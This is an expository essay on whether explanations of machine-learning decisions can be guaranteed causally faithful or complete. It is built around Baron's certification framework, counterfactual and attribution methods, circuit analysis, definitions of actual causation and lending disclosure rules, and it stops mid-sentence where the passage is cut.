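# Formal guarantees that explanations of AI outputs are causally faithful or complete

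## What a guarantee about an explanation says

An explanation method takes a machine learning model and one of its outputs and reports what led to that output. Institutions use such models to help diagnose patients, decide on loans and predict whether offenders will reoffend. Nobody understands why many of these models return the outputs they do, and explanation methods are meant to give the people affected some account of the reasons.

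Developers usually support an explanation method with tests in which it did well. A guarantee is a stronger claim, and in 2023 the philosopher Sam Baron distinguished two kinds. *Basic causal certification* guarantees that the information a method gives its users is always genuine information about causes. *Complete causal certification* guarantees that the information is always a full account of the causal factors behind the output. Whether either guarantee is possible depends on the model, the range of inputs and the definition of a cause.

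### A loan model and four ways to explain it

For most purposes a model is a function. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write a network as F: ℝⁿ → [0,1], which maps n numerical input features to a score between 0 and 1. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, add a second function, which assigns an explanation to each input. One can then judge explanations by comparing the two functions rather than by how well the explanations read.

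Take a bank whose model has four yes-or-no features. It approves an application if income is high, or if savings are high and the postcode is favoured. The form also has an entry for marital status, which the model ignores. In symbols,

approve = income OR (savings AND postcode).

The model rejects an applicant with low income, low savings and an unfavoured postcode. Of the fifteen combinations of entries that could be changed on this form, ten reverse the decision. Only two of the ten, {income} and {savings, postcode}, are minimal changes, meaning that they contain no smaller combination that also reverses the decision.

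A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Dasgupta and colleagues define it as the closest input that gets the other label, given some measure of distance. If distance is the number of entries changed, the rejected applicant learns that a high income would have led to approval, but nothing about savings or postcode.

An *attribution* gives each feature a score that is meant to state its share in the output. One common method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It starts from an approved reference application with every entry favourable, switches the entries one at a time to the applicant's values, and averages each entry's effect over all possible orders. Marital status never matters, so only the six orders of the other three entries need counting. Income changes the decision in four of them, savings in one and postcode in one,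 so the scores are 2/3 for income, 1/6 each for savings and postcode, and 0 for marital status. A model that added up points with those weights would get the same scores, so one cannot tell from the scores that savings and postcode count only as a pair.

The third kind of explanation concerns the inside of the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Its typical product is a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation that is said to produce a given behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence but replace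 the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) on every connection outside the circuit with activations from a different, misleading input, a technique called *patching*. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit passes. Circuits often contain less than 5% of the model's connections, so the test often replaces the activations on more than 95% of them.

Finally, a language model can write out reasons for its answer, either before or after giving it. Text written before the answer is called a *chain of thought*. Either kind of text is easy to read but may have little to do with the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the steps that influenced the output, and that researchers can check this only through proxies because they cannot observe the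 decision process directly.

### Interventions and the choice of variables

To say which of these reports is true, one needs an account of causes. Most of the work on guarantees uses a *structural causal model*: a set of variables, with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. For the bank, add an intermediate variable called "second route":

second route = savings AND postcode
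approve = income OR second route.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. If an engineer forces "second route" to true for the rejected applicant, the first equation no longer applies, savings and postcode stay as they were, and the model approves. Patching is the same operation on a real network.

Interventions separate causes from correlations. A model may approve married applicants more often than single ones because their incomes tend to be higher, even though changing only the marital status entry never changes the output.

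The philosopher James Woodward based a definition on this idea. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or the probabilities of Y's values) while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. Which values are allowed affects what counts as a cause. Baron fixes the other variables at their actual values, so income is the only one of the four entries that caused the rejection, because raising savings alone does nothing for someone with an unfavoured postcode. If one may instead fix the postcode at "favoured", savings is also a cause.

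The *variable set*, the chosen way of dividing the system into variables, matters just as much. If we merge savings and postcode into a single variable with four possible values, an intervention on that variable reverses the decision with income held at its actual value. The pair is now a cause, and savings and postcode are each what Baron calls *part of a cause*, although the model has not changed. We therefore can't say whether low savings caused the rejection until we fix the variables and the values at which to hold them. Rival definitions of an actual cause, such as that of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, settle this in different ways. Below, "the causes of the rejection" means the two minimal changes unless another definition is being used.

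### The two guarantees

Write C for the set of causes of a given output and E for the set of things a method reports about it. Basic certification requires that, for every model and input in scope, everything in E is also in C. Complete certification requires that everything in C is also in E. (Baron's own procedure for checking the second guarantee begins by checking the first. Stating them as two separate inclusions makes it possible to ask about each alone.)

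Neither guarantee implies the other. A method that always reports exactly one minimal change never reports anything false, but for the rejected applicant it leaves out {savings, postcode}. A method that lists every entry on the form leaves nothing out, but it includes marital status, which doesn't cause anything the model does. Even a blank report satisfies the first guarantee. Each guarantee is therefore easy to meet on its own. It is harder to meet both, or to meet one with a method that still tells people something useful.

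Baron links the second guarantee to people's ability to contest decisions. If postcode is an improper ground for refusing credit, an applicant who is told only about income cannot tell whether they have a case.

Both guarantees say "always", so one false or missing cause is enough to refute one. Establishing one requires checking every case or having a proof that covers the unchecked cases. The bank's form allows sixteen different applications, so an auditor could check them all, but a form with a hundred yes-or-no entries allows about 10³⁰. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described the same problem in research on language systems. Many papers had shown by counterexample that a method was unfaithful, while a proof of faithfulness might require checking the entire input space. They expected more negative results, arguing that an explanation approximates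 the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They proposed that researchers instead measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input space.

That argument seems strong against methods that compress a large network into a few words or a heat map. It is weaker against a report about a single decision, since the list of two minimal changes for the rejected applicant is not an approximation. The proposal to restrict the claim to certain models and inputs is also compatible with a guarantee, since the claim can still be required to hold for all of them.

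American lenders already have two duties that resemble the two guarantees. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation of the rule on loan denials, the reasons a lender discloses must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender must include every factor that was a principal reason. The second duty is weaker than complete certification because it covers only principal reasons. The comment also advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not prescribe a method for choosing them.

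The choice can matter a good deal. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley scores. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Correcting either credit history or credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the entry for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

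### Other meanings of "complete"

Several technical literatures use "complete" for properties that have little to do with whether an explanation leaves out causes. Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution complete when its scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, the baseline. Their method, integrated gradients, has this property. It adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

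They also give an example that shows how little the property implies about causes. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number and gives the second a score of zero, while the Shapley method gives each a half. Both sets of scores add up to 1. Yet setting only the second number to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the second number is a cause under Woodward's definition, even though a "complete" attribution gives it a score of zero. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls such scores "a complete account of function change", which is correct about the sum but easy to misread as a claim about causes. The sum also depends on the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the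 requirement becomes contradictory without one. A model that always returns 5 depends on no feature, so every score should be zero, yet the scores would have to add up to 5.

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, borrow the word "completeness" from logic. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that mattered for an image classifier's label, and they treat it as a proof that the network gives the image that label. To check the proof, they keep only the highest-ranked pixels, grey out the rest and average the label's probability over different numbers of kept pixels. A method is complete if this average is at least a fraction α of the label's probability on the full image, and sound if it is at most 1/β times that probability, with α and β as close to 1 as possible. They also require soundness because the position of the grey pixels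 can itself carry a signal. In one case, the network gave an image of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 of being a frog, but a mask chosen to support "frog" raised the average to about 0.71.

A map that passes both tests may still omit causes. Low income and low savings guarantee the applicant's rejection whatever the postcode, so a "proof" that displays those two entries is complete in the logical sense even though it omits postcode. Soundness in this sense also differs from basic certification, because it concerns how strongly the displayed pixels support each label, not whether each one is a cause.

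Research on circuits comes closer to Baron's meaning. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study behind the John and Mary example, describes a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the behaviour alone. A researcher who finds only one can reproduce the behaviour but has missed half the mechanism. The paper therefore defines a circuit as complete if it and the full model still perform alike when any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. The single circuit fails this test because removing all of it leaves the researcher's account with no parts, while the model can still use the second circuit. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of parts, so the study could test only a sample. Its circuit for GPT-2 small, an early language model, achieved 87% of the model's performance on the task. Random removals revealed no serious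 gap between the circuit and the model, but a search designed to find bad cases found a removal that opened a gap equal to 87% of the model's original performance.

Other circuit studies take completeness for granted. *Position* (2026), an audit of unstated assumptions in this research, lists one such assumption behind patching, that the chosen components account for all causal pathways. Some studies also use "complete" more loosely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls a circuit of 189 components complete within the relevant layers after finding that the circuit alone outperformed the intact model (a margin of 0.89 against 0.55 on one kind of label).

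### Meanings of "faithful"

"Faithful" is the usual word for the first guarantee, and its meaning is no more settled. Jacovi and Goldberg use it for an explanation that accurately represents the model's reasoning, as opposed to a *plausible* one, which convinces people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model when the highlighted words looked sensible, even though every explanation would be false.

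In practice, researchers replace the general idea of faithfulness with measures they can compute. Shanklin and colleagues compare several, two of which are easy to apply to the loan. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in support for the decision when one removes the features that the explanation names. *Sufficiency* is the drop when one keeps only those features. Suppose the explanation is "income", and one removes a feature by replacing its value with the favourable one. If one removes income, the model approves the loan, so the explanation gets the best possible score on comprehensiveness. If one keeps the low income and replaces the rest, the model still approves, because of savings and postcode, so the same explanation gets the worst possible score on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general notion of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation means, and that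 this has to be decided by how the explanation is used. A causal guarantee specifies part of that meaning in advance by fixing a definition of a cause.

Measures based on prediction are less closely tied to causes. Dasgupta and colleagues call an explanation system consistent to the extent that inputs with the same explanation get the same output. They prove that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, is perfectly consistent, using only the fact that the scores add up. But a system that answered "marital status" for every rejection and "postcode" for every approval would also be perfectly consistent, whatever the real causes were. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts a language model's explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but an explanation could pass it while citing only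 a correlate of the real cause, or while omitting a cause that rarely affects the output.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Both guarantees concern what caused the model's output, not cause and effect among the things the model is about. People who earn more can save more, but income and savings are separate entries on the form, and either can be changed alone. Marriage may raise a household's income and so lead to an approval, even though the model ignores the entry for marital status. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same point about science, using two models that reproduce a phenomenon equally well, one through internal structure that matches the phenomenon's own and one through a different structure. An explanation could be faithful to either model, so evidence about which one mirrors nature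 has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the training data or independent theory. The CFPB's rule similarly requires a lender to disclose the age of the applicant's car if that was an actual reason for the denial, even if its relation to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

A cause is not always something the applicant can change. Many counterfactual methods look for feasible changes, which makes sense for advice but works against completeness. A rejected applicant may be unable to move to a favoured postcode, but still has reason to know that the postcode affected the decision.

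## The argument that nearest counterfactuals name causes but can omit some

Baron introduced the two guarantees to assess explanation methods that search for the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. He concluded that these methods meet the basic guarantee but not the complete one. He seems right that they do not meet the complete guarantee. However, they meet the basic one only with an extra condition, because Baron's argument that they meet it would also make marital status part of the cause of the bank's rejection.

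### How the search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a simple form of explanation for automated decisions. For instance, a bank would tell an applicant that it refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. They argued that none of these aims requires knowing how the model works internally.

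To find such a statement, one keeps the trained model f fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input and y′ is the output they wanted. The first term is large when the altered input misses that output, and the second is large when the altered input is far from the real one. The search repeats with larger and larger values of the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

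d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which adds up the size of the change in each feature k. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies from person to person, so a £5,000 change in income counts for less where incomes vary a lot. A sum of this kind also tends to favour answers that alter only a few features.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they asked what changes to the inputs would have produced an average prediction. With a plain sum of squared changes as the distance, the counterfactual for the first student lowered the grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the distance above, the counterfactual for the same student and network left the grade average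 unchanged and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

Race appeared in the answers for the two black students, who would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored somewhat higher in the exam. It did not appear in the answers for the three white students. Wachter and colleagues warned against treating its absence as evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts a decision depends on. Baron's second result is a more formal version of the same point.

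### Why Baron needed a definition of a cause

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on counterfactual methods and concluded that the main algorithms have no basis in a formal theory of causation, and that the resulting explanations report spurious correlations rather than causes. Baron took this as a challenge. Nobody had yet used a definition of a cause to check what these methods return.

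The charge of spurious correlation seems too strong if the question is what caused the model's output. Part of the argument concerns methods that fit a simpler substitute to the model, and a substitute can pick up correlations. A search that runs the real model on altered inputs avoids this problem. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that causes are easier to establish for a computer system than for nature, because one can change an input and observe the decision. Chou and colleagues also single out one method for its use of structural causal models, but that method is meant to advise people on how to act. It therefore needs a model of how a person's circumstances affect one another in the world, not of how the bank's software works.

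Baron considered two definitions of causation. One is David Lewis's, on which one event causes another if, roughly, the second would not have happened without the first. If that were sufficient, every true counterfactual would report a cause, and the basic guarantee would follow immediately. But nobody, for example, can write the word "party" without writing the "a", yet writing the "a" does not seem to cause the writing of the word. Lewis dealt with such cases by requiring the two events to be independent, and by ranking imagined situations according to how well they preserve the actual world's laws of nature and particular facts. Baron replied that philosophers have found counterexamples to this restricted version too.

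Lewis's account is also difficult to apply here because his ranking compares whole possible worlds, while the distance d compares entries on a form. The nearest input by one standard may not be the nearest by the other. Wachter and colleagues thought their approach was closer to Pearl's interventions than to Lewis's account.

Baron therefore chose Woodward's definition, under which one variable causes another if an intervention on the first changes the second. The choice may matter less for a bank's model than in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests that Lewis's theory works as well as it does because his ranking roughly picks out the relationships that are stable under interventions. For Baron's purposes, the main advantage of Woodward's definition is that it translates directly into a test.

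The test assigns every input feature to exactly one variable and adds a variable for the output, whose two values are the actual output and the alternative that the person cares about. One then tries every possible value of each input variable in turn, holding the others at their actual values. If any value reverses the output, however far it is from the actual value, the variable is a cause. Checking the basic guarantee requires testing the features that the method's counterfactuals alter, and checking the complete guarantee requires testing all the other features too.

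### The basic guarantee and the problem of marital status

If each variable contains only one feature, the method can fail even the basic guarantee. A counterfactual might alter savings and postcode together, although neither would reverse the rejection alone. Such cases are common, and Baron notes that it can take changes to more than 20 features to reverse an output. He therefore allows a variable to contain several features. (No feature may belong to two variables, because one could not then change the first variable while holding the second fixed.)

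With this change, the basic guarantee holds for any counterfactual the method returns. All the features the counterfactual alters can be grouped into one variable. Setting that variable to the altered values reverses the output, since otherwise the counterfactual would not be true. The group is therefore a cause, and each feature in it is either a cause or part of one.

However, this works for any altered feature, including one that the model never uses. Suppose a method correctly tells the rejected applicant that a high income and a change of marital status would have led to approval. If we group the two features into one variable, intervening on it reverses the rejection. Marital status is then part of a cause by Baron's definition, because it belongs to a cause in conjunction with income, although it is not a cause on its own. In one of Baron's examples, a counterfactual changes income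 and marital status together, and he infers that both are parts of a cause without asking whether income alone would have been enough.

If changing some set of features reverses a decision, then changing the same set plus any feature the model ignores reverses it too. Every ignored feature is therefore part of a cause of every decision that could have gone the other way. This makes the basic guarantee very easy to satisfy. It is a bigger problem for the complete guarantee, because a full list of causes would have to include race as part of a cause for every rejected applicant, whether or not the model used race.

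Fernández-Loría and colleagues remove this fault by defining an explanation as a set of inputs such that changing the whole set changes the decision, but changing only some of its members does not. Income and marital status together fail this condition because changing income alone changes the decision. More generally, if changing a set that contains an ignored feature reverses the decision, changing the set without that feature also reverses it, so no ignored feature can appear in an explanation. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause includes a similar minimality requirement.

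### Nearest counterfactuals are minimal, if the search is exact

Baron's conclusion concerned the *nearest* counterfactuals, and we can prove that these do not have the fault. Let x′ be the nearest input that reverses the decision. Suppose we could return some of its changed features to their actual values and the decision would still be reversed. The distance is a sum with one positive term for each changed feature, so removing those terms would make the new input nearer than x′, which contradicts the assumption that x′ was nearest. Undoing any of the changes therefore restores the original decision. Undoing a change to marital status never does that, so a nearest counterfactual cannot include such a change.

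The counterfactual is therefore minimal only in the sense that none of its changes is superfluous given the values it contains. A smaller set of features might still reverse the decision at other values. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives an example in which a bank's model declines a loan application from Mr Jones, whose income is $32,000. The model would have approved him at $35,000, or at $34,000 if he also enrolled on an MBA. If enrolment adds less distance than an extra $1,000 of income, the nearest counterfactual is the one with the MBA. Undoing either of its changes restores the rejection, even though a larger increase in income would have been enough without the MBA. This does not seem to threaten the basic guarantee, because the model does respond to the MBA.

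A bigger concern is that many methods do not find the nearest counterfactual. The optimiser that Wachter and colleagues used can stop at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports that for tree ensembles, which are models built from many decision trees, heuristic searches regularly return counterfactuals that are far from optimal, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. The proof above does not apply to counterfactuals that are not the nearest, and they may contain changes that have no effect.

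*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model and the distance into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any input within a given distance reverses the decision. Repeating this check over a narrowing range of distances finds a counterfactual whose distance is within a margin, chosen in advance, of the smallest possible. Any useless change that remains must be smaller than this margin, because undoing a larger one would give a counterfactual nearer than the solver has shown to be possible. On a form with only yes-or-no entries, a small enough margin excludes useless changes. For neural networks, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, obtained guarantees on distance with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation technique. On three datasets, including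 one on credit, their running times were comparable to those of gradient-based searches, which offer no such guarantee.

An auditor can also repair an inexact answer afterwards. Starting from any counterfactual, the auditor returns one altered feature at a time to its original value, and keeps it there if the decision stays reversed. This is repeated until no single remaining change can be undone without losing the reversal. For a hundred-entry form with every entry altered, this would take at most about 5,000 runs of the model. The result may not be the nearest counterfactual, but every remaining change makes a difference to the decision when the other altered features keep their new values. A version of the basic guarantee is therefore available for any model an auditor can run, without access to its internal workings.

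### What the nearest counterfactual leaves out

Baron's argument against the complete guarantee needs only two altered inputs. One reverses the decision by changing feature A, and the other, which is further from the original input, reverses it by changing feature B. Both features are causes under Woodward's definition, but the method returns only the nearer input and so reports only A. Similarly, the rejected bank applicant learns about income but not about savings or postcode.

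An omitted cause may be one that would have to change a lot to reverse the decision. In one of Baron's examples, an applicant called Sara is 25, earns 60k and has 20k in savings and 200k of debt. The method finds small changes to her income, savings and age that would each have reversed the decision. If the model would also have approved her with no debt, debt would be a cause too, but a change of 200k might well be too large for the list.

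Whoever chooses the distance measure can exploit this. Baron imagines a bank that deliberately builds a measure that puts any change to race further away than a change to some other feature. Applicants would then never see race in their explanations, even if it had caused their rejections.

Changing a single weight in the distance measure can be enough to do this. In the loan example, suppose that a change to income counts as 3, a change to savings as 1 and a change to postcode as 1. The rejected applicant's nearest counterfactual then changes savings and postcode, at a distance of 2. If the bank raises the weight of postcode to 5, the distance of that counterfactual rises to 6, and the method instead returns the change to income, at a distance of 3. Both explanations are true and the model has not changed, but the applicant learns about the postcode only from the first.

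A bank could end up in this position without bad intentions. The formula that Wachter and colleagues recommend divides by a feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless people split exactly in half. When it is zero, a developer has to choose the feature's weight some other way. This can happen with race, which the law school data record as 0 or 1.

If every change that would reverse the decision includes race, the nearest one must include it too, whatever weights the bank uses to measure distance. The bank can therefore hide race only from applicants who could also have succeeded through some change that didn't involve race. That group may be large, and its members could still have grounds for complaint.

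Methods that search only for feasible changes typically rule out changes to protected characteristics, so they will almost certainly omit race when it is a cause.

Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one might concern something the person cannot change. This should reduce omissions but does not guarantee completeness, since a list of five counterfactuals may leave out a sixth.

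### Actual values or some values

A list's completeness also depends on whether the other variables must keep their *actual* values, as Baron requires, or may take *some* other values, as Woodward's wording allows. Baron's reading is closer to a strategy the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for identifying the causes of a particular event. For the rejected applicant, both readings eventually yield income, savings and postcode.

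The two readings give different answers for an applicant with a high income, low savings and an unfavoured postcode, whom the bank approves. On one reading, the other entries stay at their actual values, and only income is a cause of the approval. Raising her savings or improving her postcode would not have changed the outcome, and no minimal change that leads to rejection includes either of them. On the other reading, we may set income to low and postcode to favoured. Savings then decides the outcome, so it counts as a cause, and so does postcode by the same reasoning, although neither contributed to the approval.

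On this second reading, the applicant's own data don't matter. A feature counts as a cause if changing it would change the output for at least one input, so all sixteen possible applications get the same list of causes. This could help an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses race, and Baron suggests a similar check before a model goes into use. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what happened in their own case. Baron's departure from Woodward's wording therefore seems sensible, but anyone offering a guarantee should state which reading it uses.

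### A list of causes and a list of advice

Baron's solution is to give people two lists. The first contains all the causes of the decision. To compile it, one runs the test with a separate variable for each feature to find those that are causes on their own, then tries the possible groupings to find those that are parts of causes. His sample list for a model with six inputs has four entries: the first feature was a cause on its own, the second and third were parts of a single cause, the remaining three were parts of another, and there were no other causes, which is the guarantee that the list is complete.

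The second list contains counterfactuals chosen because they are feasible, close or otherwise helpful. Baron keeps it separate because people need different information to contest a decision than to improve their chances.

For the rejected applicant, the first list should show income as a cause on its own, savings and postcode as parts of a single cause, and no other causes. Baron's procedure, as he describes it, would also record income together with marital status. His sample list contains no such overlapping groups, so he may have had minimal sets in mind, but that requirement needs to be explicit.

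Baron anticipates the objection that a complete list would be too long for anyone to take in. He proposes storing the list in a searchable database, so that an applicant who suspects their postcode counted against them can look it up. This seems a good answer, provided the groups are minimal. Otherwise a search for any feature on the form would find a match. He leaves open whether anyone could compute such a list for a realistic model.

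Baron also considers the worry that input features often depend on one another, while the test assumes that one can be changed with the others held fixed. He answers by putting dependent features into the same variable. If every feature depended on every other, there would be only one variable, and Baron accepts that all the features would be parts of a cause. The problem of marital status would then apply to the whole form.

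The concession is rarely necessary, since an auditor can usually change one entry on a form and leave the others alone. One reason to treat features separately, according to Wachter and colleagues, is that people may use an explanation to check their data for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not come with mistakes in the others. Grouping features makes more sense when the bank calculates one entry from others, as with a debt-to-income ratio.

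The University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a later project that Baron leads with Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg. The project aims to develop explanations of AI decisions from the same philosophical theory.

### Whether counterfactuals explain without an equation

White and d'Avila Garcez also start from Woodward but reach a more critical conclusion. On Woodward's account, an explanation needs both a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect and examples of what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactuals supply only the examples. If Mr Jones learns that an income of $35,000 would have been enough, he cannot tell whether the model's output changes gradually with income or only once income reaches that figure. He also doesn't find out about the MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez compare this to doing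 physics by collecting individual instances without looking for the equations behind them.

Their own method, CLEAR, fits a regression equation to the model's outputs for inputs similar to the person's, and reports how well the equation predicts real counterfactuals. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 0.57. The equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04.

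This objection concerns how much people understand, and it would apply even to a list that met both guarantees. It is strongest for the approved applicant, whose complete list of causes contains only income. The list doesn't show her that high savings and a favoured postcode would have protected her if her income had been lower, although the bank's formula does.

For a large network, however, any equation short enough to read is likely to be an approximation, which brings back the risk of false causes. A regression fitted to a sample of inputs can give a small weight to a feature that the model ignores. Weights also share a weakness with the Shapley scores for the loan, which did not show that savings and postcode count only as a pair. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that even changing all the features with large weights might not reverse a decision. An equation therefore seems better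 as an addition to Baron's lists than as a replacement.

### What lenders have to disclose

The legal duties to give reasons do not require everything on Baron's first list. In the United States, a lender that relied on the nearest counterfactual could break the CFPB's requirement to disclose every principal reason, for example by naming only income when postcode was also a principal reason. The CFPB's accuracy requirement applies to each notice separately, so a lender can comply without showing that its method will always be accurate.

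The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues interpreted this as a right to a general overview of the system, and argued that the regulation contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and indicated that telling them to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. Wachter and colleagues had proposed a similar kind of explanation. A lender could provide one by giving a true counterfactual about income that leaves out the postcode.

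## Cases on which definitions of a cause disagree

Baron checked explanations against one definition of a cause. A report about a decision that is true or complete under that definition can be false or incomplete under another. Researchers compare definitions on small test cases, some of which resemble structures inside real neural networks.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Lewis's basic condition, that the effect would not have happened without the cause, matches the *but-for test* that courts often use. The test fails when something else would have produced the effect anyway. If two fires reach a house and either would have burned it down, the test counts neither fire as a cause.

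Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 that repairs the test, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition applies to a structural causal model M in a context u, which fixes everything the model takes as given. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an *actual cause* of φ if three conditions hold:

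- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- AC2: for some set of other variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative values x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that when we change X to x′, we may also hold any other variables at the values they actually had (the *contingency*). X passes if the outcome then disappears. AC3 removes anything superfluous from the cause. Without it, as Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC3 likewise keeps marital status out of the causes of the bank's rejection.

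For the rejected applicant, the definition gives the two minimal changes already described. Halpern, like Baron, counts savings and postcode each as part of a cause.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed contingencies in which W takes values it did not actually have. A story by Mark Hopkins and Pearl shows why these contingencies need careful restriction. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, but only C shoots. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun caused the death, because it would have made a difference if B had shot and C had not. The bank's formula has the same structure. If an applicant has a high income, high savings and an unfavoured postcode, the 2001 version counts her savings as a cause of her approval, although they contributed nothing. The 2005 and 2015 versions avoid this result.

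Under all three versions, anything that passes the but-for test is a cause. Halpern knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and thought the best one could do was to show that a definition is useful.

### Two fires, two rocks and a switch

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, compared definitions on three cases in which the but-for test finds no cause. One is the burning house, a case of *overdetermination*:

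house burns = fire 1 OR fire 2.

In the next, a case of *preemption*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws
Billy hits = Billy throws AND NOT Suzy hits
bottle shatters = Suzy hits OR Billy hits.

The last is a *switch* that sends current down one of two paths to the same lamp:

path 1 = switch
path 2 = NOT switch
lamp = path 1 OR path 2.

When either of two fires would be enough to produce the outcome, the two are a cause only jointly under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Neither is a cause alone, because the other fire must be held at its actual value, which means it still burns and produces the outcome. The older versions of the definition let us suppose the other fire away, so each fire counts as a cause separately.

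To test Suzy's throw, we freeze "Billy hits" at its actual value, false. If Suzy then does not throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, since Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

The same procedure counts the switch position as a cause of the light, which is odd because the lamp would have been on in either position. If we freeze path 2 at its actual value, off, and then move the switch, both paths are off and the lamp goes out.

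In 2018 Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed that something is a cause only if it helped to produce the outcome and some alternative to it would not have. This excludes the switch, since either position lights the lamp, and Suzy's throw, since not throwing would have let Billy's rock hit. Beckers's later definition, CNESS, excludes a candidate only if the alternative would have produced the outcome along the same path. It therefore counts both Suzy's throw and the switch as causes.

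| Definition | Each fire | Suzy's throw | Switch position |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | cause only jointly | cause | cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| CNESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | cause | cause | not a cause |

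Lee and Bareinboim take the verdicts in the last row to be the correct ones, and designed their definition to deliver them. It lets us set other variables to any values, but only variables that a change in X would leave alone. X = x is then a cause if some alternative x′ meets three conditions:

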